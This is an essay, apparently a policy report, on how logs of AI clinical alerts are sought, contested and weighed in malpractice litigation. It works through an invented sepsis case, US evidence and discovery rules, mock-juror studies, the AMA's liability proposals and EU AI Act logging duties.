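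That test suits a dispute about a doctored chart better than one about a dismissed alert. The family in the invented case doesn't claim that anyone altered the records. They want to know what the physician saw and did at 03:20, which is closer to the purpose in *Gilbert*. If the chart doesn't mention the alert, they also have a good answer to the argument that defeated the first *Harms* motion, that the log merely duplicates the chart. A narrower request than the one in *Vargas*, which concerned 17 days of entries, would also help. The family could begin with entries from 03:00 to 09:40, plus any later edits.

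### Who extracts the data, and from where

"The audit log" can mean several different reports from the same software. In *Audit Trail Use in Medical Negligence Cases*, Maalouf and Abramson describe a medical practice that handed over an incomplete log that showed the defendant had edited the record, but not what the edit changed. The plaintiff's lawyers pursued the missing data and credit it with helping to resolve the case.

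Some plaintiffs therefore want their own expert present when the hospital extracts the data. The Illinois State Bar Association's *Burnette v. Nockels* (2025) summarizes an Illinois appellate ruling from that December. The trial court had allowed a live inspection, with the plaintiff's technical consultant overseeing an unfiltered extraction from the hospital's system. The appellate court affirmed in part and vacated in part, but it found that the trial court had used its discretion reasonably and approved its reliance on discovery rules rather than federal regulations. HIPAA's audit rule helps a plaintiff argue that a log must exist, but it doesn't entitle the plaintiff to a copy.

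The data may also be on another company's servers. In *Peck v. Chung* (New York Courts, 2026), the plaintiffs sought a new, unmodified audit trail and the revision history from CureMD, the company that supplied the physician's record software. They were not suing CureMD. Alternatively, they asked to have their expert inspect its database in person. The family could face the same problem with the maker of the sepsis model, and a litigation hold that covers only the hospital's computers would not protect the maker's copy.

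Trial Magazine, a publication for plaintiffs' lawyers, advises them to get the software's manual, which explains how to access the audit trails. It describes the most potent tool as the deposition of a representative whom the hospital must prepare on listed topics. These include how the hospital maintains and retrieves its logs, and its "data map", which shows where it stores electronic records. For an AI alert, the lawyer would also want to request the model's version, its threshold, the display template and any logs that the maker holds. A lawyer who asks only for the EHR audit log might receive a record of every click from that night without learning that the model's score was 0.81.

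Hospitals have legitimate objections to producing audit trails. Marshall Dennehey, a law firm that represents defendants, cites *Bentley v. Highlands Hospital*, a 2016 federal ruling from Kentucky, on undue burden. An expert may need weeks to interpret months of raw entries from a long hospital stay. Staff who remember the system may also leave before the dispute ends. In the New York Supreme Court's *De La Rosa v. New York and Presbyterian Hospital* (2026), the plaintiff sued in 2017 and in April 2026 was still seeking audit trails for 37 days of admission.

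### Peer-review and patient-safety privilege

State laws protect peer review, in which clinicians assess each other's care, because staff are more likely to speak frankly about a hospital's mistakes if a plaintiff's lawyer can't obtain what they said. New York's law covers the records of a hospital's quality-assurance committee, except what a defendant said at a meeting about the care now in dispute. Federal courts apply the state's privilege in an ordinary malpractice case, but most have refused to recognise a peer-review privilege for claims under federal law.

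The federal Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 adds a separate privilege for "patient safety work product". This includes analyses that a hospital prepares for, and reports to, a patient safety organisation, an outside body that collects information about errors and helps hospitals learn from them. The privilege does not cover the patient's medical record or other original records. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), Florida's Supreme Court held that it also does not cover incident reports that state law required the hospital to keep.

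The hospital in the invented case would have a weak claim of privilege over the log, because the software created it during ordinary care, and sending a copy to a safety committee does not change that. The hospital would have a much stronger claim over the committee's analysis of why the physician dismissed the alert. The parties could still dispute part of the log, because it also lists who opened the chart after the septic shock, and the hospital may want to redact entries that reveal how its reviewers worked.

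The privilege could hurt the family most if they want to blame the hospital as well as the physician. Suppose a committee learned a year earlier that doctors dismissed 95% of sepsis alerts, but it didn't change the alert threshold. Its report would be strong evidence that the hospital knew about the problem, but it may be privileged. If the IT department calculated the same percentage for routine maintenance, the family could probably get it. Otherwise their expert could try to recalculate it from the raw logs, but the family would have to persuade a judge to order the hospital to hand over data on thousands of other patients.

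### When the log is gone

Spoliation means losing or destroying evidence that a party had a duty to keep. In federal court, Civil Rule 37(e) governs the loss of electronic data. It applies only if a party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve data it should have kept, and the data cannot be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side's case, the judge can order measures to cure the harm, such as letting the lawyers tell the jury about the loss. The judge can impose severe penalties, such as telling jurors to presume that the missing data was unfavorable or deciding the case outright, only after finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence.

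State courts hear most malpractice suits, and their rules may be stricter. New York's highest court held in *Pegasus Aviation I v. Varig Logistica* (2015) that even negligent destruction of evidence can justify a sanction. The party seeking the sanction must prove that the lost evidence was relevant to its case, unless the destruction was deliberate or grossly negligent, in which case the court presumes relevance.

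If the sepsis log expired after 90 days and the hospital had no reason to expect a suit by then, the family would get no remedy under either approach. If it expired in month 12, after the law firm's letter, a federal judge who found only carelessness could not tell jurors to presume that the log was unfavorable to the hospital. A New York judge could allow jurors to infer this if the family showed that the log was relevant. The family could show that fairly easily if the EHR audit log still recorded a dismissal at 03:20, but the hospital would use the same entry to argue that losing the sepsis log hardly matters.

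A hospital is therefore usually legally safe if it deletes records on a schedule before anyone expects a claim, even if the deletion hurts the patient's case. This seems to me a gap in the law for AI logs, because a patient may never learn that an alert existed and so has no reason to ask anyone to keep the record.

### From the hospital's server to the jury

Before jurors see a log, the judge has to deal with hearsay and authenticity. The Federal Rules of Evidence bind only federal courts, but most states have modelled their own rules on them.

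Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers to prove it is true. Courts usually exclude it because nobody can cross-examine the speaker. The federal definition covers only statements by people. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeal court held that a map marker Google Earth had placed automatically was not hearsay. By the same reasoning, an automatic score of 0.81 is not hearsay either.

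The reason a physician typed when dismissing the alert is a person's statement, so the hearsay rules apply. If the family offers it against the physician, it is admissible as an opposing party's statement. If the physician offers it in defence, it needs a hearsay exception, most likely Rule 803(6) on business records. That exception requires that someone with knowledge made the record, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time of the event. The hospital must also have kept the record in the course of its regular activity and made such records as a regular practice. A records custodian or another qualified person has to confirm all this, in court or by certificate. The judge can still exclude the record if the other side shows that its source or the way it was made indicates that it is untrustworthy.

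That last point could depend on when the physician entered the reason. A reason typed at 03:20 would probably qualify. One added at 10:15, after the patient had gone into shock, looks more like a defence than a record of care, and the audit log would show the delay. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the US Supreme Court excluded a statement that a railroad had taken from a train driver two days after a crash. The Court reasoned that the railroad's business was running trains and that the statement was useful mainly for litigation.

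A party authenticates evidence by showing that it is what the party says it is. For a machine's output, Rule 901(b)(9) lets the party do this by describing the process and showing that it produces an accurate result. Since 2017, Rule 902(13) has let a qualified person certify this in writing, so the hospital's IT manager needn't come to court unless there's a dispute. Rule 902(14) also allows written certification for copied data, which the certifier typically checks by comparing the hashes of the copy and the original.

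The wording of 901(b)(9) has drawn criticism for confusing whether a record is genuine with whether it is accurate. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, discusses proposals to abolish the rule and a warning from the evidence committee's reporter that doing so could disrupt the authentication of simple machine-generated evidence. A certificate may establish that the sepsis model produced a score of 0.81 at 03:12, even though the patient's true risk was much lower. Britain's Post Office prosecutions, in which courts convicted branch managers on faulty data from the Horizon accounting system, show the danger of assuming that such records are accurate.

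At trial, the log is probably most useful for testing testimony. If the physician testifies that they checked the lab results before dismissing the alert, a log entry at 03:10 recording that check supports the claim, and the lack of one undermines it. Researchers have also used mock jurors to study how a recorded override affects blame.

### Proposed Rule 707

Evidence Rule 702 requires a judge to check that a human expert's methods are reliable before the expert testifies. The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) worried that a party could avoid this check by offering an AI system's conclusion without an expert, perhaps through a technician who ran the system but doesn't know how it works. Its proposed Rule 707 would apply the same reliability standards to the AI's output. According to the law firm Proskauer, the committee gave the example of a malpractice case in which an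 AI diagnostic report concluded that a physician had missed a diagnosis.

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 is not in force. The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish it and took public comments from August 2025 to February 2026. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad, and some thought there was no problem to solve yet. In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule but continued to revise it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated then that no version could take effect for more than three years. According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, the committee scheduled a symposium for October to consider whether the rule was needed at all. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* has since described officials as moving towards shelving the AI rules project.

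The May redraft would apply to artificial intelligence, and its definition includes systems that make predictions or recommendations, so it would cover a sepsis model. A party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output. In exceptional circumstances, other proof, such as convincing validation tests, could be enough. Under the draft note, judges should also consider which records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. If that guidance survives, poor logging could become a reason to exclude an AI system's conclusion.

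In the invented case, whether Rule 707 would apply depends on why the family offers the score. If they offer 0.81 to prove that the patient had sepsis at 03:12, they are using the model's output as expert testimony, and the rule would apply. If they offer it only to prove that the physician had received a warning, its accuracy is a separate question and the rule probably wouldn't apply. The family needs the warning for their argument about the physician's conduct, and can call a human expert to testify about whether the patient was septic. I expect most malpractice plaintiffs to take this second approach.

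Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, argues instead for extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, so that courts could use the existing exceptions to sort good evidence from bad. His abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). The committee had thought hearsay a poor fit because its remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a machine. Under Bellin's approach, the family could still use the alert as evidence of a warning, since a statement offered only to show that somebody heard it isn't hearsay.

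The committee has also drafted a Rule 901(c) for evidence that generative AI may have fabricated, which could matter for an image of the alert screen. A party who calls the image fake would need evidence of fabrication, and the side offering the image would then have to show that it is more likely than not authentic. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) lists facts that the committee's reporter has suggested could support a challenge, including inconsistent timestamps, gaps in custody and a missing original file. Such disputes still seem rare in federal courts. Of 931 judges who answered a survey in January 2026, 15 reported that a party had challenged a photograph, video or recording as a deepfake.

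### What belongs in the chart

Because any record a hospital keeps may end up in a lawsuit, hospitals and their lawyers have begun to argue about what to keep and where. In *AI in clinical documentation*, the physician Harvey Castro (2026) argues for fuller records. Castro wants no AI recommendation to carry authority until a person has explicitly attested to it, and calls for clear labels on AI-generated content and audit trails that show "meaningful engagement". Castro worries that a physician who clicks "sign" on a note drafted by software becomes responsible for reasoning that was never really anyone's own.

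Lawyers at Epstein Becker Green, a US firm that advises health systems, are more wary. James Flynn would decide what goes in the legal medical record by asking whether an AI output materially informed or documented a clinical decision. Flynn warns that keeping too much creates its own exposure in litigation, and that extra AI material muddies the clinical narrative. Flynn's colleague Alaap Shah proposes sorting the material three ways:

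- Content that a clinician has reviewed goes in the medical record.
- Drafts and advisory content follow the hospital's retention policy.
- System logs and confidence scores go in separate technical files, which the hospital can use to show that it managed the risk.

The worry about exposure has some basis. If a diagnostic tool lists 12 possible conditions for every patient, the right one will often be among them, and a plaintiff's lawyer can cite the list as proof that the doctor had the answer. Jurors who know how the case ended may find this argument more persuasive than they should. Keeping such lists out of the clinical note also makes the note easier for the next doctor to read.

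But storing the material separately does not put it out of a court's reach, as *Vargas* established for audit logs. The more serious problem is that a hospital may not keep recommendations that nobody followed. Because the physician dismissed the 03:12 alert, the hospital could say under Flynn's test that the alert never informed a decision, and Shah's scheme could class it as advisory content to be deleted on schedule. Yet a claim that a doctor failed to act is about the information the doctor did not use. A hospital that adopts Shah's sorting should keep dismissed alerts at least until the deadline for a suit has passed. The storage costs little, and the record may equally show that the physician had a good reason to dismiss the alert.

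In England, NHS Resolution's guidance, last updated in September 2026, covers how to prepare for claims involving AI. NHS Resolution expects patients to sue the treating NHS organisation far more often than the AI's maker. Likely disputes include whether the clinician relied on the AI appropriately, whether staff used it in line with their training and its approval, and whether they disregarded its known limitations. NHS Resolution advises organisations to keep a log of their AI contracts and permitted uses, and to have access to records of which tools and versions were in use at any given time. It also wants staff to feel confident documenting their clinical reasoning alongside their use of AI.

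An inventory of model versions is a small thing to ask for, and a hospital without one will struggle to explain any alert. In the invented case, it would identify the model that produced the 0.81. The physician would still have to explain why the alert was dismissed. A single sentence typed at 03:20, such as "already on antibiotics, cultures sent", would probably be more useful in court than anything the software stored that night.

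## How a recorded agreement or override changes who is blamed

If the event log in the invented case reaches the jury, jurors learn that the sepsis model issued a warning at 03:12 and that the physician dismissed it eight minutes later. Without the log, they would know only that the patient had sepsis and the physician did not treat it in time. Too few such cases have gone to trial to show how much difference the log makes, but researchers have asked several thousand people to judge a physician on comparable facts.

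### A chemotherapy dose

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) ran the first experiment of this kind, reported in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* In March 2020 they recruited about 2,000 US adults, each of whom read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An approved AI system, in routine use at the hospital, recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg every three weeks) or a nonstandard one (4,500 mg). The physician accepted or rejected the recommendation, and in every version the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision, so a higher score means less blame.

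Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). They added German adults and German physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. The table gives the average ratings.

| AI's advice and physician's choice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
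|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

The physician in the last row both rejected the AI's recommendation and departed from standard care, and people might dislike either. Comparing physicians who gave the same treatment isolates the effect of the AI. In 2020, a physician who gave the standard dose scored 5.77 if the AI had recommended it and 4.55 if the AI had recommended something else, a difference of 1.22 points. The difference was also 1.22 for nonstandard treatment. Giving standard rather than nonstandard care raised the score by only 0.68 points. So participants cared more about whether the treatment matched the AI's recommendation than about whether it followed ordinary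 medical practice, which malpractice law has traditionally protected.

The 2023 ratings suggest that the incentive to accept AI advice has weakened, although Tobia and colleagues predicted that it would strengthen as AI became more common. The four US ratings were in the same order as before, which Tacconelli and colleagues count as a successful replication, but the AI's agreement made a difference of only 0.42 points, about a third of the earlier figure. Changing attitudes to AI may not be the whole explanation, because the two studies recruited people through different survey companies and the first excluded a third of those who finished for failing comprehension checks.

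The German physicians were more lenient than either public sample. They rated the standard dose about equally whether or not the AI had recommended it, but judged a colleague more harshly for giving nonstandard treatment against the AI's advice than for giving it with the AI's support.

### A missed brain bleed

A sepsis alert resembles a radiology case more closely, because the usual complaint in both is that the doctor missed something. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) had 1,334 US adults each read about a radiologist whom a patient was suing for missing either a brain bleed or a cancer. Participants then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, and the researchers varied only what participants learned about the AI.

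| What participants learned | Sided with patient, brain bleed | Sided with patient, cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and is wrong about 1% of the scans it clears | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but half of its positive findings are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

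When the AI had found the abnormality, support for the patient was 17 percentage points higher for the bleed and 14 higher for the cancer than with no AI. When the AI had missed it too, support was only 6 and 2 points lower, differences that could easily be chance. Missing what the AI caught therefore seems to hurt a radiologist more than sharing the AI's mistake helps. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein said that missing a finding the AI caught could be worse for a radiologist than missing it with no AI at all.

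One explanation, from Bernstein in AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026), is that people may believe AI is more accurate than it is. Jurors who believe this will see an override as ignoring a reliable warning.

### What telling jurors the error rates did

Telling participants about the AI's mistakes made them less likely to side with the patient against the radiologist. In the brain-bleed case, support for the patient fell from 72.9% to 48.8% when they learned that half of the AI's positive findings were false. That was lower than with no AI. In the cancer case, support fell by 6 and 7 points, too little to be sure of with roughly 130 people in each group.

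The false discovery rate is the share of the AI's positive findings that are wrong, and the false omission rate is the share of the scans it clears that contain the abnormality. Suppose 40 of 1,000 scans show a bleed. The AI flags 60 scans, of which 30 have a bleed, and clears 940, of which 10 have one. Its false discovery rate is 50% and its false omission rate is about 1%, the figures Bernstein and colleagues used.

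But this AI also missed 10 of the 40 bleeds, or 25%. A defence lawyer would want to tell jurors that the AI is wrong about only 1% of the scans it clears, to show that even a good tool missed this bleed. The patient's lawyer would reply that the tool misses a quarter of all bleeds, so the radiologist shouldn't have been reassured by it. Both figures are correct, so a record with only one would favour one side.

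In the sepsis case, the physician can cite an even better figure, the high false-alarm rate that Wong and colleagues measured. But if four alerts in five are false, one flagged patient in five still has a condition that can kill within hours, and the family's lawyer will argue that this was reason enough to examine the patient. The rate also averages over all alerts above a threshold, and an alert with a score of 0.81 may be more reliable than one that barely crossed it.

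Hospitals should therefore store each recommendation with the tool's error rates for that software version, site and threshold. They should also record whether the physician could see those rates, because a rate on the screen is evidence of what the physician knew when they made the decision. A rate that an expert calculates for trial can only help jurors understand the tool. Brian Sheppard, a law professor and co-author of the radiology experiments, told AJMC that simple facts such as false positive rates can strongly influence how jurors see liability.

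### Reading the scan before seeing the AI's answer

The same team then tested whether the order of work matters. In *The radiologist-AI workflow and the risk of medical malpractice claims* (2026), a radiologist again missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. Nearly 300 mock jurors were split into two groups, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. One group learned that the radiologist had read the scan only with the AI's result, and about 75% of them sided with the patient. The other group learned that the radiologist had read the scan first without the AI and then again with it, and 53% sided with the patient.

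The result is a little surprising, because the second radiologist looked at the bleed twice and missed it both times. Jurors may have taken the first reading as a sign of care, or as proof that the radiologist had formed an independent opinion. Nobody yet knows whether double reading also helps when the AI misses the abnormality (AJMC, 2026).

A radiologist who wants this protection has to be able to prove that they formed an opinion before seeing the AI's result. The software would need to save that opinion, with the time, before displaying the result. A note in the final report such as "read independently before AI review" is much weaker evidence, since the radiologist could have typed it afterwards.

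A saved first opinion can also count against the radiologist. If the radiologist first wrote "possible bleed", saw that the AI had cleared the scan and changed the report to "normal", the record would show that the radiologist had the right answer and abandoned it. The experiment didn't cover this case, but jurors seem unlikely to be lenient.

### Why the record may push doctors to defer

These results give clinicians a reason to follow the AI even when they doubt it. Suppose a physician cared only about avoiding blame, and the brain-bleed percentages applied to any choice between following and overriding an AI. A juror would side with the patient 50% of the time if the physician followed a wrong recommendation, and 73% of the time if the physician overrode a right one. If both mistakes did equal harm, following the AI would be legally safer whenever it had more than a 41% chance of being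 right (50 ÷ (50 + 73)). A physician who cared only about the patient would follow it only if that chance were above 50%.

Disclosing the error rates reduces the two percentages to 34% and 49% and leaves the break-even point at 41%. Jurors who are told the error rates are more forgiving of both mistakes, but overriding the AI is no safer relative to agreeing with it than before.

The pressure is greater for sepsis alerts because wrongly dismissing one can be fatal. An unnecessary response usually leads to some blood tests and perhaps a course of antibiotics, and few patients would sue over that. At the accuracy Wong and colleagues measured, a doctor who acted on every alert would respond to about three to seven patients without sepsis for each patient who had it. Those responses take staff away from other patients, but no log connects any harm to those patients with the alert.

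Clinicians have noticed the legal risk. In interviews for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, physicians worried about what would happen if their assessment of a patient conflicted with an AI's recommendation. *Radiologist burnout* reports that some institutions keep AI findings permanently with the images, so a lawyer could find every disagreement years later.

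There is less evidence that doctors defer to AI. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists who used an AI tool for brain bleeds. Half trusted it when it agreed with them, and only two trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. Hospital doctors also still dismiss most pop-up alerts. Either the legal incentive to defer influences doctors less than their own judgement and workload, or it has yet to take effect because so few lawsuits have depended on an AI log. Even without a legal incentive, clinicians can defer through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence.

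Defensive writing seems more likely than outright deference because it is easier. A radiologist can reject the AI's finding and add a stock sentence such as "AI output reviewed and considered". If every override includes that sentence, it is useless to a later reader. None of these experiments tested whether a recorded reason, even one specific to the patient, changes jurors' minds. This is the most important gap in this research for anyone designing such a record.

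### How far the experiments predict real verdicts

These participants read a short scenario online instead of hearing days of testimony, as real jurors do. At a trial, a defence expert could explain why the bleed was hard to see or why the ward ignores most alerts, and the patient's expert could circle the bleed on the scan. Tobia and colleagues acknowledge that opposing experts might change the result, though the direction isn't obvious.

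The absolute percentages are probably too high. More than half of participants sided with the patient even when the radiologist had used no AI. In real malpractice trials, physicians win 80% to 90% of cases with weak evidence of negligence and about half of those with strong evidence, according to *Twenty Years of Evidence on the Outcomes of Malpractice Claims* (Peters, 2009). The differences between versions of the story are more informative, because every group read an equally simplified one.

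Deliberation might widen those differences. If juries of 12 were drawn at random from the participants, 39% of juries would start with a majority for the patient when 50% of individuals side with the patient, and 92% would when 72.9% of individuals do. Juries often reach the verdict their first majority favored, so a gap of 23 points between individuals could become a much larger gap between verdicts. But a few jurors who understand false alarms might persuade the rest, and none of the experiments here let participants talk to each other.

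Every patient in the stories also came to harm, so the experiments measure how likely blame is after an injury, not how likely the injury is. As Tobia and colleagues point out, a physician who is confident that the AI is wrong may still reduce the overall risk of a lawsuit by overriding it, because a patient who recovers has nothing to sue over.

Most claims settle before trial, and the findings could matter more in settlement than at trial. Sheppard told Radiology Business that they help in deciding whether to settle. A hospital's lawyer who knows these percentages and sees an override in the log will probably offer more.

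### The American Medical Association's proposals

Participants in the experiments judged only whether the doctor was at fault. The AMA (American Medical Association), the largest physicians' group in the US, wants the law to consider the responsibility of others too. On 29 October 2026 it published a framework that gives distinct responsibilities to physicians, AI makers and the health systems that deploy AI. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports the AMA's argument that physicians shouldn't have to be the safeguard against AI harming patients when much of its development and deployment is outside their control. The AMA also objects to indemnification clauses in makers' contracts, which require one party to cover another's legal losses, according to Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*.

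Two weeks later the AMA went further. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a new policy that calls for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Makers would have to carry enough liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. A hospital, insurer or maker that requires doctors to use a particular product would be responsible for harm from its errors. Legislators would have to enact these proposals.

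The best argument for the AMA's position is that the person who clicks may have little control over the decision. Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, imagine a clinic that introduces an accurate AI tool, for example for sepsis, and reduces its physicians to checking the output. Because checking is quick, the clinic also gives them more patients, which leaves them too little time to check properly. They remain the obvious people to blame, and Giorgetti and colleagues borrow the term "liability sponge" for someone in that position. The AMA adds an example in which an AI makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete lab results and the physician may be unable to verify the recommendation.

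Hospitals generally want AI makers to monitor how their systems perform, Bettelheim reports, because hospitals can't easily find flaws in software they can't inspect. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, opposes monitoring after sale that adds burdens regardless of a product's risk.

A liability shield for doctors could harm patients. Bettelheim cites an Alabama wrongful death case over a heart-screening tool, in which the software developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. If a shield had protected the doctor as well, the family might have had nobody to sue. The AMA proposes making the maker or the hospital pay instead, but that would protect patients only if legislators passed both halves of the proposal. A shield could also give doctors less reason to question a doubtful recommendation.

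The shield would not protect the physician in the invented case either, because it covers harm from a faulty AI product and this alert was right. It could protect a doctor who follows a wrong recommendation, but one who overrides a right recommendation would remain as exposed as before. Judging by the figures from the radiology experiments, jurors already blame the second doctor more. Unless the shield also protected reasonable overrides, it would increase the pressure to defer to the AI.

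Dividing responsibility among three parties has a different drawback, because the family would have to investigate all of them and each could blame the other two. The law on claims against makers is also unsettled. HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* describes plaintiffs' attempts to apply strict product liability, under which a maker can be liable for a defective product even if it was not careless. Courts are struggling to apply that doctrine to software that changes after it is sold.

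Each arrangement would also turn on different facts, so the choice affects what hospitals need to record.

| Who would bear the loss | What the record would have to show |
|---|---|
| The physician | What the screen displayed and when, any opinion formed beforehand, the reason for the decision, and how much time the physician had |
| The maker | The version, the data the model received, its output, and the limitations and error rates the maker had disclosed |
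| The health system | Whether use was compulsory, who set the threshold, the staffing that night, and any earlier complaints about the alert |
| The maker or health system, with a shield for the physician | The instructions for use in force that day, whether the physician followed them, and whether the physician could have checked the inputs |

The health system's row would probably be the hardest to fill. The only record of whether use was compulsory may be a policy document that the hospital has since replaced, and staffing may be recorded only in a rota that nobody linked to the alert.

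## What EU law requires to be logged and what an injured person can obtain

Suppose the hospital in the invented case is in Munich. US judges apply general rules of evidence to whatever logs a hospital has, but the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, will make logging compulsory for many AI systems. The Act's strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems, which include most AI in medical devices, as well as systems that rank job applicants, score borrowers or price health insurance.

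The Act's logging duties don't apply yet. Once they do, the logs will mainly serve the maker, the hospital and the authorities that supervise them. The Act doesn't entitle patients to see the logs, so an injured person has to rely on data-protection law, product-liability law and national malpractice law.

### What the AI Act requires, article by article

*Article 12* requires the maker to build the system so that it can automatically record events throughout its lifetime. These events must be relevant to detecting that the system has become risky or has changed substantially, to monitoring it after sale, or to helping the deployer monitor it in use. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, the system must be able to record at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified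 the result.

For every other high-risk system, Article 12 gives the purposes of logging but doesn't list what to record. The maker of a sepsis model could log each score with its inputs, or only software errors and version changes, and defend either choice as appropriate to the system's intended purpose. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), which describes an AI tool for finding gaps in compliance with the Act, mistakenly treats a system ID, timestamp, input reference, output, operator ID and risk flags as mandatory fields. They are sensible things to log, but Article 12 doesn't list them for a sepsis model.

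The Act's explanatory recital on records, reproduced in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), lists traceability, checking compliance and monitoring as the reasons for keeping them. The recital doesn't mention helping an injured person prove a claim.

Article 19 requires the maker to keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) imposes the same minimum on the deployer. The duty to keep the log will fall mostly on the hospital if the sepsis model runs on the hospital's own servers, and mostly on the maker if it runs in the maker's cloud. Under Article 13, the maker's instructions must explain, where relevant, how the deployer can collect, store and interpret the logs.

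Six months is a short time to keep records for a dispute about medical care. The family in the invented case sued after 22 months, so a hospital that kept only the minimum would have deleted the alert 16 months earlier. ComplexDiscovery, a legal-technology publication, outlines a course that proposes retention is what separates an engineer's monitoring from evidence.

Article 26(5) requires the hospital to monitor the system according to the maker's instructions. If the hospital has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must tell the maker and the authority and stop using the system. It must also report any serious incident immediately. The hospital can hardly meet these duties without analysing its logs, but it could meet them using monthly totals, without ever looking at an individual patient's alert.

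Article 14 requires the maker to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse its output. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires anyone to record what the overseer did. A working dismiss button would help satisfy Article 14 even if the software never logged who pressed it.

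As *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out, each organisation has to work out for itself whether its use is high-risk and whether it counts as maker or deployer. The answer can change, because under Article 25 a hospital that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it takes on the maker's duties, including those in Articles 12 and 19.

### When the duties start, and for which medical devices

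The logging duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems and a year later for regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time.

| Type of system | Duties start |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed fields, such as hiring, credit, health insurance and emergency triage | 2 December 2027 |
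| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for use by public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

The Commission wanted the start date to depend on its finding that the standards were ready. The Parliament and the Council rejected that and chose fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Makers therefore know their deadline, but it could arrive before the standards are finished.

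Medical AI is high-risk if it is a device, or a safety component of one, and an outside body has to assess the device before sale. The law firm Taylor Wessing says this covers the vast majority of AI medical devices, including diagnostic imaging and clinical decision-support software. The sepsis model would very probably qualify, since EU device law requires outside assessment of software that informs diagnosis or treatment. Industry groups lobbied unsuccessfully for makers to meet the AI requirements through device law alone, so makers will have to comply with both sets of rules.

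Under the Omnibus, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where device law already gives equivalent protection, and it can then limit a maker's duties under Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. Those articles cover logging capability, human oversight and the maker's retention duties. They do not include Article 26, so the hospital could still have to keep logs for six months from a device whose maker had a reduced duty to produce them. Device law has no obvious equivalent of Article 12, so the case for relaxing that article's logging requirement looks weak. But in December 2025 the Commission also proposed making the device regulations the primary framework, with the AI Act applying only to a limited extent. If legislators agree, the logging duty for a sepsis model could be reduced before it takes effect.

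Older products are a bigger gap, because a system already on the market before the start date is exempt until its design changes significantly. The Omnibus clarifies that the exemption also covers later copies of the same type and model. The Munich hospital could install a sepsis model in 2030 that first went on sale in 2027, and neither the maker nor the hospital would have to keep logs if the design was unchanged. The 2030 deadline in the table would close this gap for public authorities, but it isn't clear that a public hospital counts as one.

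### What the draft standards add

Article 12 has no general list of fields, so technical standards will in practice determine much of what makers log. A maker who follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a standard gains that status only after the Commission has reviewed it and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

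The international draft standard ISO/IEC 24970 and the European draft prEN 18229-1 both deal with logging. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the international standard supplies the technical foundation and the European one connects it to the Act. Smith reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft. The European draft went out to national standards bodies for comment on 28 May 2026, and publication is planned for the end of May 2027. That would leave about six months before the first high-risk duties start, and the Commission must also complete its review in that time.

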